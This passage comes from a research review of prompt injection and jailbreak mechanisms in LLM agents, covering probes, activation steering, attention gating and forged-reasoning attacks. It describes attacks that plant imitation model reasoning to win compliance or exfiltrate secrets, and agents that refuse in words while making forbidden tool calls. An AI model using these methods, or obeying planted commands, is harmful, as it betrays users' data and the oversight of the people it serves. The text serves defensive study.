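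The direction is supposed to represent source role, but both requests in a pair are genuine orders from the user. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two requests differ in the tool they need and not in role. If the direction carried only source role, both requests would have about the same position along it, and the swap would do almost nothing. The swap changed nearly every choice, so the direction must also vary with the tool that the request calls for. The experiment shows that activity along this direction can control the choice of tool, but it does not show that the model chose a tool because it had mistaken data for an order.

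They tested injections more directly with a different edit. For each prompt, they measured how far the activation along d exceeded the average for harmless prompts, then subtracted 32 times the excess. In simple tests with commands planted in tool outputs, this lowered the attack success rate of Qwen-2.5-7B from 46% to 26% without reducing its accuracy on harmless tasks. Because the edit pushes activations far past the harmless average, the result shows that a strong push can block some attacks, but it is weaker evidence about what normally determines whether the model obeys.

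### The role direction fails in a realistic benchmark

The same direction did almost nothing in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, a travel service, an office workspace and the messaging service Slack. AgentDojo gives an agent an ordinary task from its user and plants an attacker's command in material that the agent reads on the way. Yu and colleagues applied several edits to 240 runs in the Slack simulation:

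| Edit at layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 34.6% |
| Random direction | 34.2% |
| Role direction | 33.8% |
| Slack direction, on types of attack not used to compute it | 24.6% |
| Slack direction | 21.2% |

The Slack direction is the average activation from runs where the agent obeyed the attacker minus the average from runs where it resisted. It therefore captures whatever distinguishes those outcomes, which may be something other than source role. A direction computed the same way for the office workspace lowered attack success there from 31.2% to 18.8%. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, where the role direction had little effect and the model's own Slack direction had a clear effect.

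The effect of the edit also depends on which tokens and which layer it changes. In a separate set of 96 runs, 84.4% of attacks succeeded without an edit. Editing the last token before the action reduced this to 31.3%, editing the injected text reduced it to 28.1%, and editing a random token left it at 83.3%. In runs with three or more steps, attack success was 84.1% after an edit to a single token at layer 24, compared with 38.6% after the same edit at layer 20. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 removed most of this difference. The single-token edit may fail there because the agent picks the command up again from text that the edit did not change.

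Directions that worked in one setting transferred poorly to others. A direction derived from simple tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks through those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but barely changed the rates for attacks through Slack or the agent's stored memory. A direction derived from memory attacks cut their success rate from 62.4% to 18.5%, but had little effect on attacks through tool outputs. Yet the researchers could read source role in all three channels with a probe, and its AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958 when they removed the part of the activations that identified the channel.

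One interpretation is that the settings share a role signal but each links that signal to actions differently. For Slack and the workspace, the method suggests a simpler possibility. Agents that obey an attacker take Slack actions in Slack and workspace actions in the workspace, so a direction that separates obedient from resistant runs may encode those particular actions. It would then transfer poorly even if the model judged authority the same way in every setting.

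Most of the attacks in these tests were chosen in advance. Adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 27.4% of the time with the edit and 26.3% without it, so the edit did not help. On Qwen, the edit reduced the attack success rate from 85.1% to 8.5% for plainly worded commands, but only from 74.2% to 62.1% for commands that concealed their meaning.

### Exposure in the hidden states

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also takes most of its data from AgentDojo. It looks for signs in an agent's activations that the agent has just read an injected command, whether or not it goes on to obey. The eight open-weight models range from 2 billion parameters to Kimi-K3's 2.8 trillion, so this is one of the few studies to measure the internals of the largest models.

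Dong and colleagues trained a probe for each model on two of the simulated applications, two types of attack and two sets of instructions to the agent, then tested it on applications, attacks and instructions that had not appeared in training. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979. Two base models, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions or refuse, reached 0.945 and 0.964. Dong and colleagues conclude that models already encode exposure to injections before their developers train them to behave as assistants.

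But a probe may pass this kind of test without detecting the injection. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) raised this concern earlier, in a study of one agent that works from screenshots. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) followed Dong and colleagues' procedure on six models. They also gave a simple classifier seven numbers about each conversation, such as how many steps the agent had taken and how long the latest tool output was. The classifier reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 without any access to the model's activations. Such numbers can help identify AgentDojo's injections, which arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer.

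A fairer test compares each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. On this test, in applications the probes had seen in training, the median AUROC of standard probes fell from 0.99 to 0.87. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 80% of the clean twins, 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack, and 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Probes that flag all of these are detecting instruction-like text at a certain point in a conversation more than a violation of authority.

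Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data. The AUROC against clean twins rose to 0.98, and the probes flagged only 17% of the twins and 11% of the look-alikes. In new applications, the AUROC was 0.92. So the activations contain information about the injection itself, although probably less than the first results suggested. The result for base models needs the same check, because position and length alone can produce scores about as high.

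The probes may partly be detecting just the wording. Kale and Vishwanath found that a simple word-frequency classifier, trained on the same improved data, distinguished AgentDojo's attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did.

To find out what their probes had picked up, Dong and colleagues gave each model pairs of opposing statements about its situation and read the probability it assigned to each. They then looked for statements whose probabilities tracked both the probe's score and the presence of an injection. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. For GPT-oss-20B, it was that a tool result seemed to contain malicious instructions. The first resembles a judgement about source, and the second is closer to a judgement about harm. These matches are only correlations and depend on the statements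 the researchers supplied, but they suggest that probes trained for the same purpose may pick up something closer to content safety in one model than in another.

### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had detected it. The turns came from some of the benchmark's hardest settings, so they overstate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. Another language model read the agent's written reasoning and next action, and sorted the turns into three groups. In 30.9% of turns, the agent never mentioned the risk in its reasoning. In 47.0%, it recognised the risk but did not defend itself successfully. In the remaining 22.1%, it reasoned defensively and acted safely.

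The middle group matters most for explaining security failures. Because these agents noticed the problem but did not act on it, better detection alone would not have stopped them. A jailbroken model can fail in the same way, by detecting harm and answering anyway.

The researchers then used the probe to trigger extra reasoning. When its score passed a threshold, they started the model's reasoning with a short warning about untrusted content and an instruction to keep to the user's original task, and they did the same for the next three turns. On difficult settings, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B, from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 44.0% to 7.0% for GPT-oss-20B.

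Dong and colleagues see this as evidence that the exposure signal becomes useful once reasoning connects it to the next action. But inserting the same passage at every turn, without consulting the probe, blocked attacks about as well. The attack success rate fell to 3.6% for Qwen3-8B and was the same as with the probe for the other two models, so the passage itself appears to have produced the resistance. The probe limited the damage to ordinary work. Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of harmless tasks when the probe triggered the passage, 54.3% when the passage was always present, and 65.6% with no defence.

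Some agents obeyed the injected command even with the warning in their reasoning. Across 4,260 runs at different thresholds, the researchers found 108 such failures in which the probe had worked. In one, the agent correctly identified the restaurant the user wanted, wrote that it would provide the details, and then sent an email to the attacker's address. An agent can therefore describe the user's task correctly and still make the wrong tool call.

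The signal also persisted when another model rewrote attacks until they worked. In runs with these successful attacks, the probe for Qwen3-8B still distinguished injected from clean moments with an AUROC of 0.999. The agent obeyed the commands even though its activations clearly reflected them. The attacker had searched only for commands that the agent would obey, not ones that would also fool the probe, so this result is weak evidence of how the probe would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

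### Detecting an attack and predicting its success

If an agent can register an injection and still obey it, the signal that detects injections may not be the one that determines whether the agent obeys. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* tested this by comparing five internal measures on 2,000 attacks against each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The study split the attacks by whether the model had followed the injected command, then tested how well each measure distinguished each group from the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

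PIShield is a probe trained to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones. The J-lens translates activations into words the model may be about to use, and the study searched those words for concepts related to attacks. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has shifted from its original instruction. The role probe measures how much the injected text resembles system text. The last method is the exposure probe of Dong and colleagues.

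| Method | Qwen: obeyed | Qwen: resisted | Gemma: obeyed | Gemma: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

All values are AUROCs. PIShield and the J-lens were better at detecting attacks that the models resisted, while the other three were better at detecting attacks that they obeyed. Blatant attacks may be easy to recognise and reject, whereas a subtle command may influence the answer without producing a strong sign that the model recognised it.

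The study attributes the split mainly to what each method was built to detect. That explanation does not fit the exposure probe, which was also trained to detect whether an injection was present but did better on successful attacks. The training examples may matter as much as the stated target.

The study also didn't use the same attacks in both groups, so wording could account for some of the differences. To obtain more successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and a method might have responded to their shared wording. This is less of a concern for Qwen, where they made up only 53 of 800 and Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was just as large.

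### Where the attention goes

Attention Tracker (Hung et al., 2025) suggests that what a model attends to just before it answers is closely related to whether it obeys an injected command. For each new token, an attention head assigns the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1, then gathers more information from the tokens with larger weights. Hung and colleagues found that during an injection, certain heads shift their weight from the original instruction to the injected one, which they called the distraction effect. Types of attack with higher success rates produced more distraction.

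Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, used attention to separate the presence of an injection from its success. For each head, let I be the total weight that the last token of the prompt gives to the developer's instruction, and D the weight that it gives to the data. Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their measure is

ρ = I / (I + D)

A ratio near 1 means that the head attends mainly to the instruction, and a ratio near 0 means that it attends mainly to the data. The researchers trained one probe on these ratios to detect injections and another to predict whether the model would obey them. In Qwen3-8B, the detection probe relied on about 10 heads per task and the obedience probe on 100 to 300, with little overlap.

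Qin and colleagues take the lack of overlap as evidence that detecting an injection and being hijacked by it are distinct phenomena inside the model. The training data may explain part of it. They trained the second probe only on prompts that contained injections, so heads that merely indicate whether one is present would not have helped it. Predictions of which attacks would succeed are more convincing evidence. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, the detection score in BASIS predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained on success. However, the models were doing text tasks such as translation and summarising, not using tools.

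An observed shift in attention does not establish that distraction causes obedience. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, came closer to testing this by changing attention directly. They added learned gates to GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.3-70B and left all the original weights unchanged. The software around the model marks each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the role tags. Tool output usually counts as untrusted. Each gate multiplies the attention that a head gives to one of these categories by a number between 0 and 1, after which the head rescales its weights so that they again add up to 1. If w is the original weight of token j and s is the gate for that token's category, the new weight is

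w′ⱼ = sⱼwⱼ / Σₖ sₖwₖ

Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to an injected command, 0.3 to the user's request and 0.1 to the role tags. Multiplying these weights by gates of 0.1, 1 and 0.9 gives 0.06, 0.3 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives final weights of about 0.13 for the command, 0.67 for the request and 0.20 for the tags.

The gates depend on the categories of both the attending token and the token it attends to, so each head has nine numbers. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, which makes 46,080 numbers in total. Shilov and colleagues trained them on examples in which the preferred answer followed the user's instruction and the rejected answer followed an injected one.

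They tested the result with RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful injections. This is a much harder test than the fixed attacks in most studies of activations.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The table gives the highest attack success rate among the trained attackers. SecAlign used the same training examples but adjusted millions of parameters throughout the model. The comparison suggests that limiting the change to attention helped, and that attention to untrusted text helps cause the model to obey injected commands. It does not show that every injection succeeds through distraction.

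The low figures for the gated models may also overstate how well the defence works. An attacker trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3.2% of the time during training, so it had few successes to learn from. An attack with full access to the model's internals could still break the gates, though reaching a 50% success rate took about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model.

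The gates also cut the share of harmless tasks Llama completed in one agent benchmark, AgentDyn, from 33.7% to 18.3%. AgentDyn includes outside instructions that help with the user's task, and gates that treat all tool output as untrusted may block these too. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that strict separation does not suit such tasks, and that the gates only enforce a boundary someone else has set.

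Most heads learned to reduce their attention to untrusted text, but a minority learned to increase it. To find out what this minority did, the researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any injected commands. The model flagged 11.0% of injections without gates, 28.2% with only the gates that increased attention to untrusted text, and 3.6% with only the gates that reduced it.

With all the gates active, the model flagged only 3.1% of injections, though it obeyed fewer of them than the undefended model did (0.37% compared with 0.86%). Even the undefended model rarely obeyed, so the difference in detection is the clearer result. Reducing the influence of untrusted text made the agent less likely to warn its user about an attack.

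## Can the same internal error produce both failures?

Ye and colleagues argue that the same error, which they call role confusion, can cause both kinds of failure. The model represents untrusted text as if it came from a more trusted role, and the text gains that role's authority. In a security failure, an agent mistakes a line on a web page for a request from its user and obeys it. In a content-safety failure, a chatbot mistakes part of its user's message for its own reasoning and may answer a harmful request because it continues as if it had already decided to. Their study makes the strongest case so far for a shared mechanism, because it used one attack and one type of probe on both kinds of failure.

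### How a model tells who is speaking

The role probes, which learned only the effect of the tags, give the probability that each token belongs to each role. The most important probabilities here are the reasoning score, which is the probability that a token belongs to the model's own reasoning, and the user score, which is the probability that it belongs to text from the user.

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. Under the correct tags, the average reasoning score was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under user tags, as if the user had typed all of it, the reasoning had a reasoning score of 85% and a user score of only 2%.

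They then took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages into tool output, which is where an injected command would appear.

| Model | User score under user tags | User score under tool tags | Tool score under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

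If tags determined how a model represents its input, the user score would fall to about zero in the third column. Instead, the tool tag lowered it by only 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model, but their figures support a weaker claim. The tag also raised the tool score in every model, so it had some effect on the activations, and a probe built to detect that effect might do so well. The experiment shows that style moves activations in the same direction as a tag, and usually further.

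### One attack on chatbots and agents

To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues wrote text that imitated a model's own reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request was allowed. They tried it on 313 harmful chat requests with six OpenAI models from 2025. Without the imitation, the models complied with 0–4% of requests, with or without standard jailbreaks. With it, three models complied with more than 80% of requests, and the other three, all GPT-5 models, complied with between 17% and 52%.

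The plausibility of the forged reasoning hardly mattered. Versions that justified compliance with something plainly irrelevant worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. A model that treated the text as a user's argument should have rejected the irrelevant versions more often.

In the agent experiment, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised success to 56–70% in every model tested. All of the planted text arrived as tool output, but the forged reasoning had an average reasoning score of 84% and the command had a user score of 51%. In one run, the agent noted that it should not upload secrets, then followed the forged reasoning and uploaded them.

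Rewording the chat attacks to remove the imitation made most of them fail and cut the forged text's average reasoning score from 79% to 29%. The original forgeries had scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%. Partial rewordings generally produced intermediate scores and success rates, as expected from role confusion.

The scores also predicted which attacks would work. Across 626 chat attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. But half of these attempts used the original forgeries and half used the reworded ones, so much of the rise may reflect the difference between the two versions.

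The corresponding agent test is better controlled. The researchers kept one command fixed and presented it in 212 ways, varying mainly its claimed source. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The user score still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the claimed source. In their statistical model, raising the score by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601), which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 65%.

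These results support a common cause for some jailbreaks and some injections, but with two gaps. The chat result depends on the reasoning score and the controlled agent result depends on the user score, so the tests measured two related signals rather than one. The experiments also changed only the text, not the role signal inside the model, so they did not directly test whether that signal causes the failures.

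### Newer models and the role of tags

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar agent experiment on two large open-weight models. The user asked for a summary of a business document that contained planted text meant to make the agent hand over secrets. Some versions of the planted text imitated the reasoning of one of the two models, with or without the tags that normally mark reasoning. Another version gave the task in the ordinary voice of a user. Each figure below comes from 50 runs.

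| Planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, with tags | MiniMax-M2.5, no tags | GLM-5.2, with tags | GLM-5.2, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates MiniMax's reasoning | 42% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitates GLM's reasoning | 20% | 6% | 16% | 2% |
| User's voice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a second task, planting a flaw in a code repository, text imitating MiniMax's own reasoning worked on that model in 50% of runs with tags and 10% without. Text in the user's voice again failed in every run.

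Imitating the model's reasoning therefore still works on some newer models, but style no longer seems to be the main factor. Removing the tags eliminated most of the effect on MiniMax, and most versions failed on GLM. In a separate test that used short forgeries to try to make a chatbot leak customer records, the tags raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The relative importance of tags and style seems to depend on the model.

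The comparison with the user's voice does not isolate the effect of the apparent speaker, because the forged reasoning and the user's version also differed in content. Illendula and colleagues took the forged reasoning from models they had explicitly told to carry out the task, so it already contained a decision to proceed. The version in the user's voice presented the same task as a hidden exercise.

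### Failures without impersonation

In a footnote, Ye and colleagues limit their claim about jailbreaks to those that impersonate a more trusted role, such as the system or the model itself, and acknowledge that jailbreaking is broader than this. The limit excludes many jailbreaks, such as a user's request for a weapon recipe presented as role-play. The model can correctly identify the speaker and still give the recipe. Even perfect knowledge of who is speaking would not help, because the user is entitled to make requests and the problem is what this one asks for.

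Even where the explanation applies, it does not show how forged reasoning in a chat overcomes the model's trained tendency to refuse. Ye and colleagues did not measure the refusal or harmfulness directions. The forged reasoning may lead the model to comply, as copied reasoning often did in the DeepSeek model that Yang, Meier and colleagues studied. If so, role confusion first causes the model to treat the forged text as its own reasoning, and the failure to refuse comes afterwards.

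Many injections don't need impersonation either. *SecPO* (2026) describes a way of training models against injection and examines the attacks that still succeeded. These attacks often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked an agent to repair a programming environment, and a project file listed unrelated insecure code as a requirement. The agent made the repair and also wrote the insecure code. In one benchmark, the agent still completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks.

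An agent in this position may correctly represent the project file as a file but still mistakenly let its contents determine what the task includes. *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, found something similar with planted steps that looked like part of a tutorial. On average, the same malicious goal succeeded 8.1 percentage points more often when presented as a block of code than as a written instruction. The study suggests that agents still check the intent of written instructions but run code that looks like an ordinary step, though it did not examine the models' internals to confirm this.

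Role confusion can therefore cause either failure. Some jailbreaks and some injections rely on it, while others depend on the model misjudging harm or the limits of its task.

### Two meanings of "role"

The evidence for role confusion seems to conflict with a result from the previous section. Yu and colleagues could reliably read source role from activations, even when quotation marks suggested the wrong role. If models represent roles so clearly, it is puzzling that they confuse one role with another.

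Ye and colleagues use "role" to mean the tag around a text, while Yu and colleagues use it to mean whether the user's task makes a command an order or a piece of data. All of the prompts in Yu and colleagues' test were user messages, so the tag never changed. The misleading cue was also mild, since the surrounding text still correctly indicated whether the model should execute or summarise the command, and no prompt imitated another speaker.

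*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes an email that asks when a company will release its next model. The question is data if the user wants a summary of new emails, but it calls for a reply if the user wants the assistant to answer them. Even then, a system rule against sharing project details limits what the assistant may write. The email carries a tool tag in both cases, so a model could read the tag perfectly and still need to work out what the user has authorised.

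A model could also do well on one test and badly on the other. It might understand that a summary treats its source as data, yet represent a sentence inside that source as something the user said. Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of role are related. Yu and colleagues applied their role direction, without adjusting it, to 96 agent runs in which an injection had succeeded and 96 in which it had failed. In a late layer, the direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.835. This correlation fits with role confusion, but pushing activations along the same direction barely reduced attacks in realistic tasks.

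### Recognising the source or recognising an attack

Modern models ignore many injections. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to memorised attack patterns, because models that resisted standard injections almost perfectly followed the same command when it came with forged reasoning. They argue that such a defence causes problems even when it works, because an agent that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as suspect will treat its own user's requests the same way.

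Researchers can test this explanation with harmless commands. A model that recognised the source of a planted command would ignore an instruction to use a different file format as reliably as it would ignore an instruction to steal passwords.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) provide half of this comparison. They gave 14 open-weight models harmless but conflicting instructions, such as how to capitalise data field names, and varied where each instruction came from. When the user and a tool result disagreed and the model followed one of them, it followed the user only about half to four fifths of the time. The models almost never mentioned a conflict in their replies.

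In the same study, a policy in the real system message often influenced models less than the same policy in a user message with a label naming its source. This held for every model in tasks about choosing tools and writing files, with differences of 6 to 49 percentage points. The result agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that a plain statement about where text comes from can have the same effect as a tag.

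Success rates are much lower for harmful commands. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried more than 271,000 times to make agents take harmful actions and conceal them. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

One would expect this contrast if models rely heavily on whether content looks suspicious, but it doesn't establish that they do. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the competition counted an attack only if the agent also hid it. In the study by Laddha and colleagues, the tool result came from a configuration file, which an agent might reasonably follow. No published study appears to have compared how often the same model obeys matched harmful and harmless commands planted in the same place.

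Such a study would also have to check why an agent did not obey a command. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may reject a command as illegitimate or ignore it because it is irrelevant to the current task. An ordinary test counts both as resistance, although only rejecting the command as illegitimate involves a judgement about authority.

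Recognising an instruction's source may not be enough either. Kariyappa and Suh divided failures to follow the instruction hierarchy into three kinds: the model misses a relevant instruction, ranks the instructions wrongly, or ranks them correctly but then acts against the ranking. They sorted failures by reading the models' written reasoning, which is an imperfect record of their internal processing. When instructions conflicted over protected information, Qwen3.6-35B mostly ranked them wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly ranked them correctly but then violated the ranking. When the instructions were harmless formatting rules in long conversations, the Qwen model increasingly missed them.

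In another of their tests, the system prompt required Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. When the researchers asked it directly whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right. The model could identify the conflict but didn't use that ability when responding to the request. This is evidence that not every failure of the hierarchy is a failure to perceive roles.

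Attackers can also exploit a model's reliance on suspicious content. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studied injections that make an agent refuse legitimate work. A caution-first policy backfired most in the models that were initially most robust. Strengthening refusal could therefore make a model safer against jailbreaks but more vulnerable to this kind of injection, whereas getting better at recognizing where a warning came from would let it discount a planted one.

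### The two recognition gaps

In both kinds of failure, models can detect a problem and go ahead anyway. Chua and colleagues found this with persona jailbreaks, and Dong, Liu and colleagues found it with injections. Both failures might come from the same fault, a weak link between judgement and action.

Judging harm differs from judging authority, though, because harm is often apparent from the request alone, while authority also depends on who gave the command and what the user asked for. A model can therefore detect harm without identifying the source, and can classify a harmless command as unauthorised.

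The measurements also differ, because the harmfulness direction comes mostly from chats without tools, while the probes of Dong and colleagues come from agents that had just read an injection. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* reports that such probes detected exposure to an injection in Qwen3-8B with AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, but probes trained to predict whether the attack would succeed reached only 0.825 to 0.891. Neither result shows whether the authority and harm signals feed into the same later process.

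Two similar gaps could both come from a single late stage that turns warnings into action, if that stage is weak regardless of what the warning is about. They could equally come from two separate links between warning and action that training has left incomplete.

### The missing experiment

Deciding between these possibilities would require measuring the refusal direction and an injection or role direction in the same model, and no published study appears to have done this. The closest, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026), measured harm and refusal in chats and in tool use, but every request came from the user.

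Research on other kinds of refusal offers useful study designs. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing a direction derived from safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in three models, but left roughly 30–50% of refusals made for other reasons. Partial overlap between mechanisms is therefore a realistic outcome. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared two types of refusal using 213 sets of four matched prompts, with a separate control for each type to check whether any similarity came only from the prompts' shared wording.

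A similar set of four would suit this question. The same agent would meet a harmless command from its user, a harmful command from its user, and both commands again on a web page. Let A and B be the average activations for the harmless and harmful commands from the user, and C and D the averages for the same commands on the page. The directions for harm and for outside source are then

harm = ½[(B − A) + (D − C)]

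source = ½[(C − A) + (D − B)]

Each formula changes one factor and averages over the other, so the choice of examples alone doesn't mix one direction into the other. A further check is the quantity D − B − C + A, which is zero unless the source of the command changes how the model represents harm.

The researchers would also compute the refusal direction in the usual way, then change each signal during jailbreaks and injections that normally succeed. The injected commands in this step should be harmless and ones the agent would carry out for its user, so that a stronger tendency to refuse does not block them because of their content. Only some of the jailbreaks should impersonate a trusted role.

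| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Correcting the source signal stops injections and impersonating jailbreaks, but not other jailbreaks | Role confusion is a shared error, limited to impersonation |
| Correcting the source signal stops only injections, and restoring refusal stops only jailbreaks | The two failures depend on separate signals |
| Restoring refusal stops both, while the agent still obeys the same harmless commands from its user | Harm and authority feed into a shared late stage |
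| Restoring refusal stops both, but the agent also refuses its user | The change has only made the model refuse more |

Besides making the usual comparison with random changes, the researchers would need to test several layers, because a late stage shared by both failures could be invisible early in the network. They would also need to test several independently trained models, because the jailbreaks that work vary from one pretraining run to the next.

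## Does a refusal learned in conversation carry over to actions?

Suppose an agent posts abuse on a forum because of an instruction on a web page. It may have mistaken the instruction for one from its user. But it might also have posted the abuse if its user had asked, even though the same model refuses to write abuse in a chat. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how well a model's refusals of user requests in chat carry over to user requests for actions.

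In early tests, refusals learned in conversation carried over poorly to actions. *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, reported that several models rarely refused harmful tasks despite extensive safety training in conversation. Some posted openly abusive messages when asked. Later studies measured this gap between conversation and action in newer models and looked for its cause.

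### Refusing in words while acting

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave each model simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and asked for data or actions that the field's rules forbid. Most requests used known jailbreak techniques, but some were direct. Code checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions.

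The GAP metric counts runs in which the model attempts a forbidden tool call, then refuses in its final message without revealing private data. All six models produced such runs. Even when the system prompt told them to check authorisation before using any tool, there were still 219. GPT-5.2 did worst when the system prompt encouraged tool use. It refused in words in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. Claude's rate under the same prompt was 7.2%.

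System prompts also changed how often the models avoided forbidden calls. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 31% of runs with a neutral prompt, 73% with the safety prompt and 16% with the prompt encouraging tool use. For Claude, the figures were 80%, 95% and 74%. But a run with no tool calls counts as safe on this measure, and Claude made none in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time, so the models differed mainly in how often they acted.

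Another weakness of the GAP metric is that it scores only the last message, after all tool calls have ended. A model might open a restricted record, read it and then decline to repeat its contents. That refusal comes too late, which is different from saying no and acting anyway.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found that models sometimes refuse a request in the same turn as they call a tool to act on it, before seeing the result. They gave seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page. When a model called the tool to read the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. However, reading a page does little damage by itself, and an agent might reasonably read one before deciding what to do.

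Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Behavior Beyond Text*. A user asked Gemma 3 27B to retrieve a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. The model replied that it could not do this, but in the same turn it called the tool that retrieves the record, including protected health information.

### The same request with and without tools

To measure how often refusals fail to carry over, Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. Each set presents the same request in ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools and pressure to comply. Half the sets are harmless, which leaves 384 harmful sets for each model. The prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and 20 rules written as code define what counts as an unsafe tool call. The rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, so false alarms explain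 little of the result.

Their main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call when the model has tools. Let R be the set of harmful requests that a model refuses in chat, and U the set for which it makes an unsafe call. Then

D = |R ∩ U| / |R|

where the bars mean the number of requests in a set. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it made unsafe calls for about 150 of those 289, so D = 150/289, or about 52%. Counting only requests in R keeps those that the model would have granted in chat from inflating the figure.

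| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls for those requests (D) | Unsafe calls for the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The last column was calculated by subtraction from the published rates. In every model, requests refused in chat led to fewer unsafe calls than requests that weren't refused, so refusal carries over to some extent. For Qwen the difference is only about ten percentage points, and some of it may be because blatant requests are easier to refuse in both settings.

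Model size does not explain the differences, since the Llama model is ten times the size of Command R and diverged more. Command R's figure is low mostly because the model tended not to use tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

Added pressure raised the divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models. Most of the divergence therefore appears without any jailbreak. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered it in all five models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, but did not eliminate it in any.

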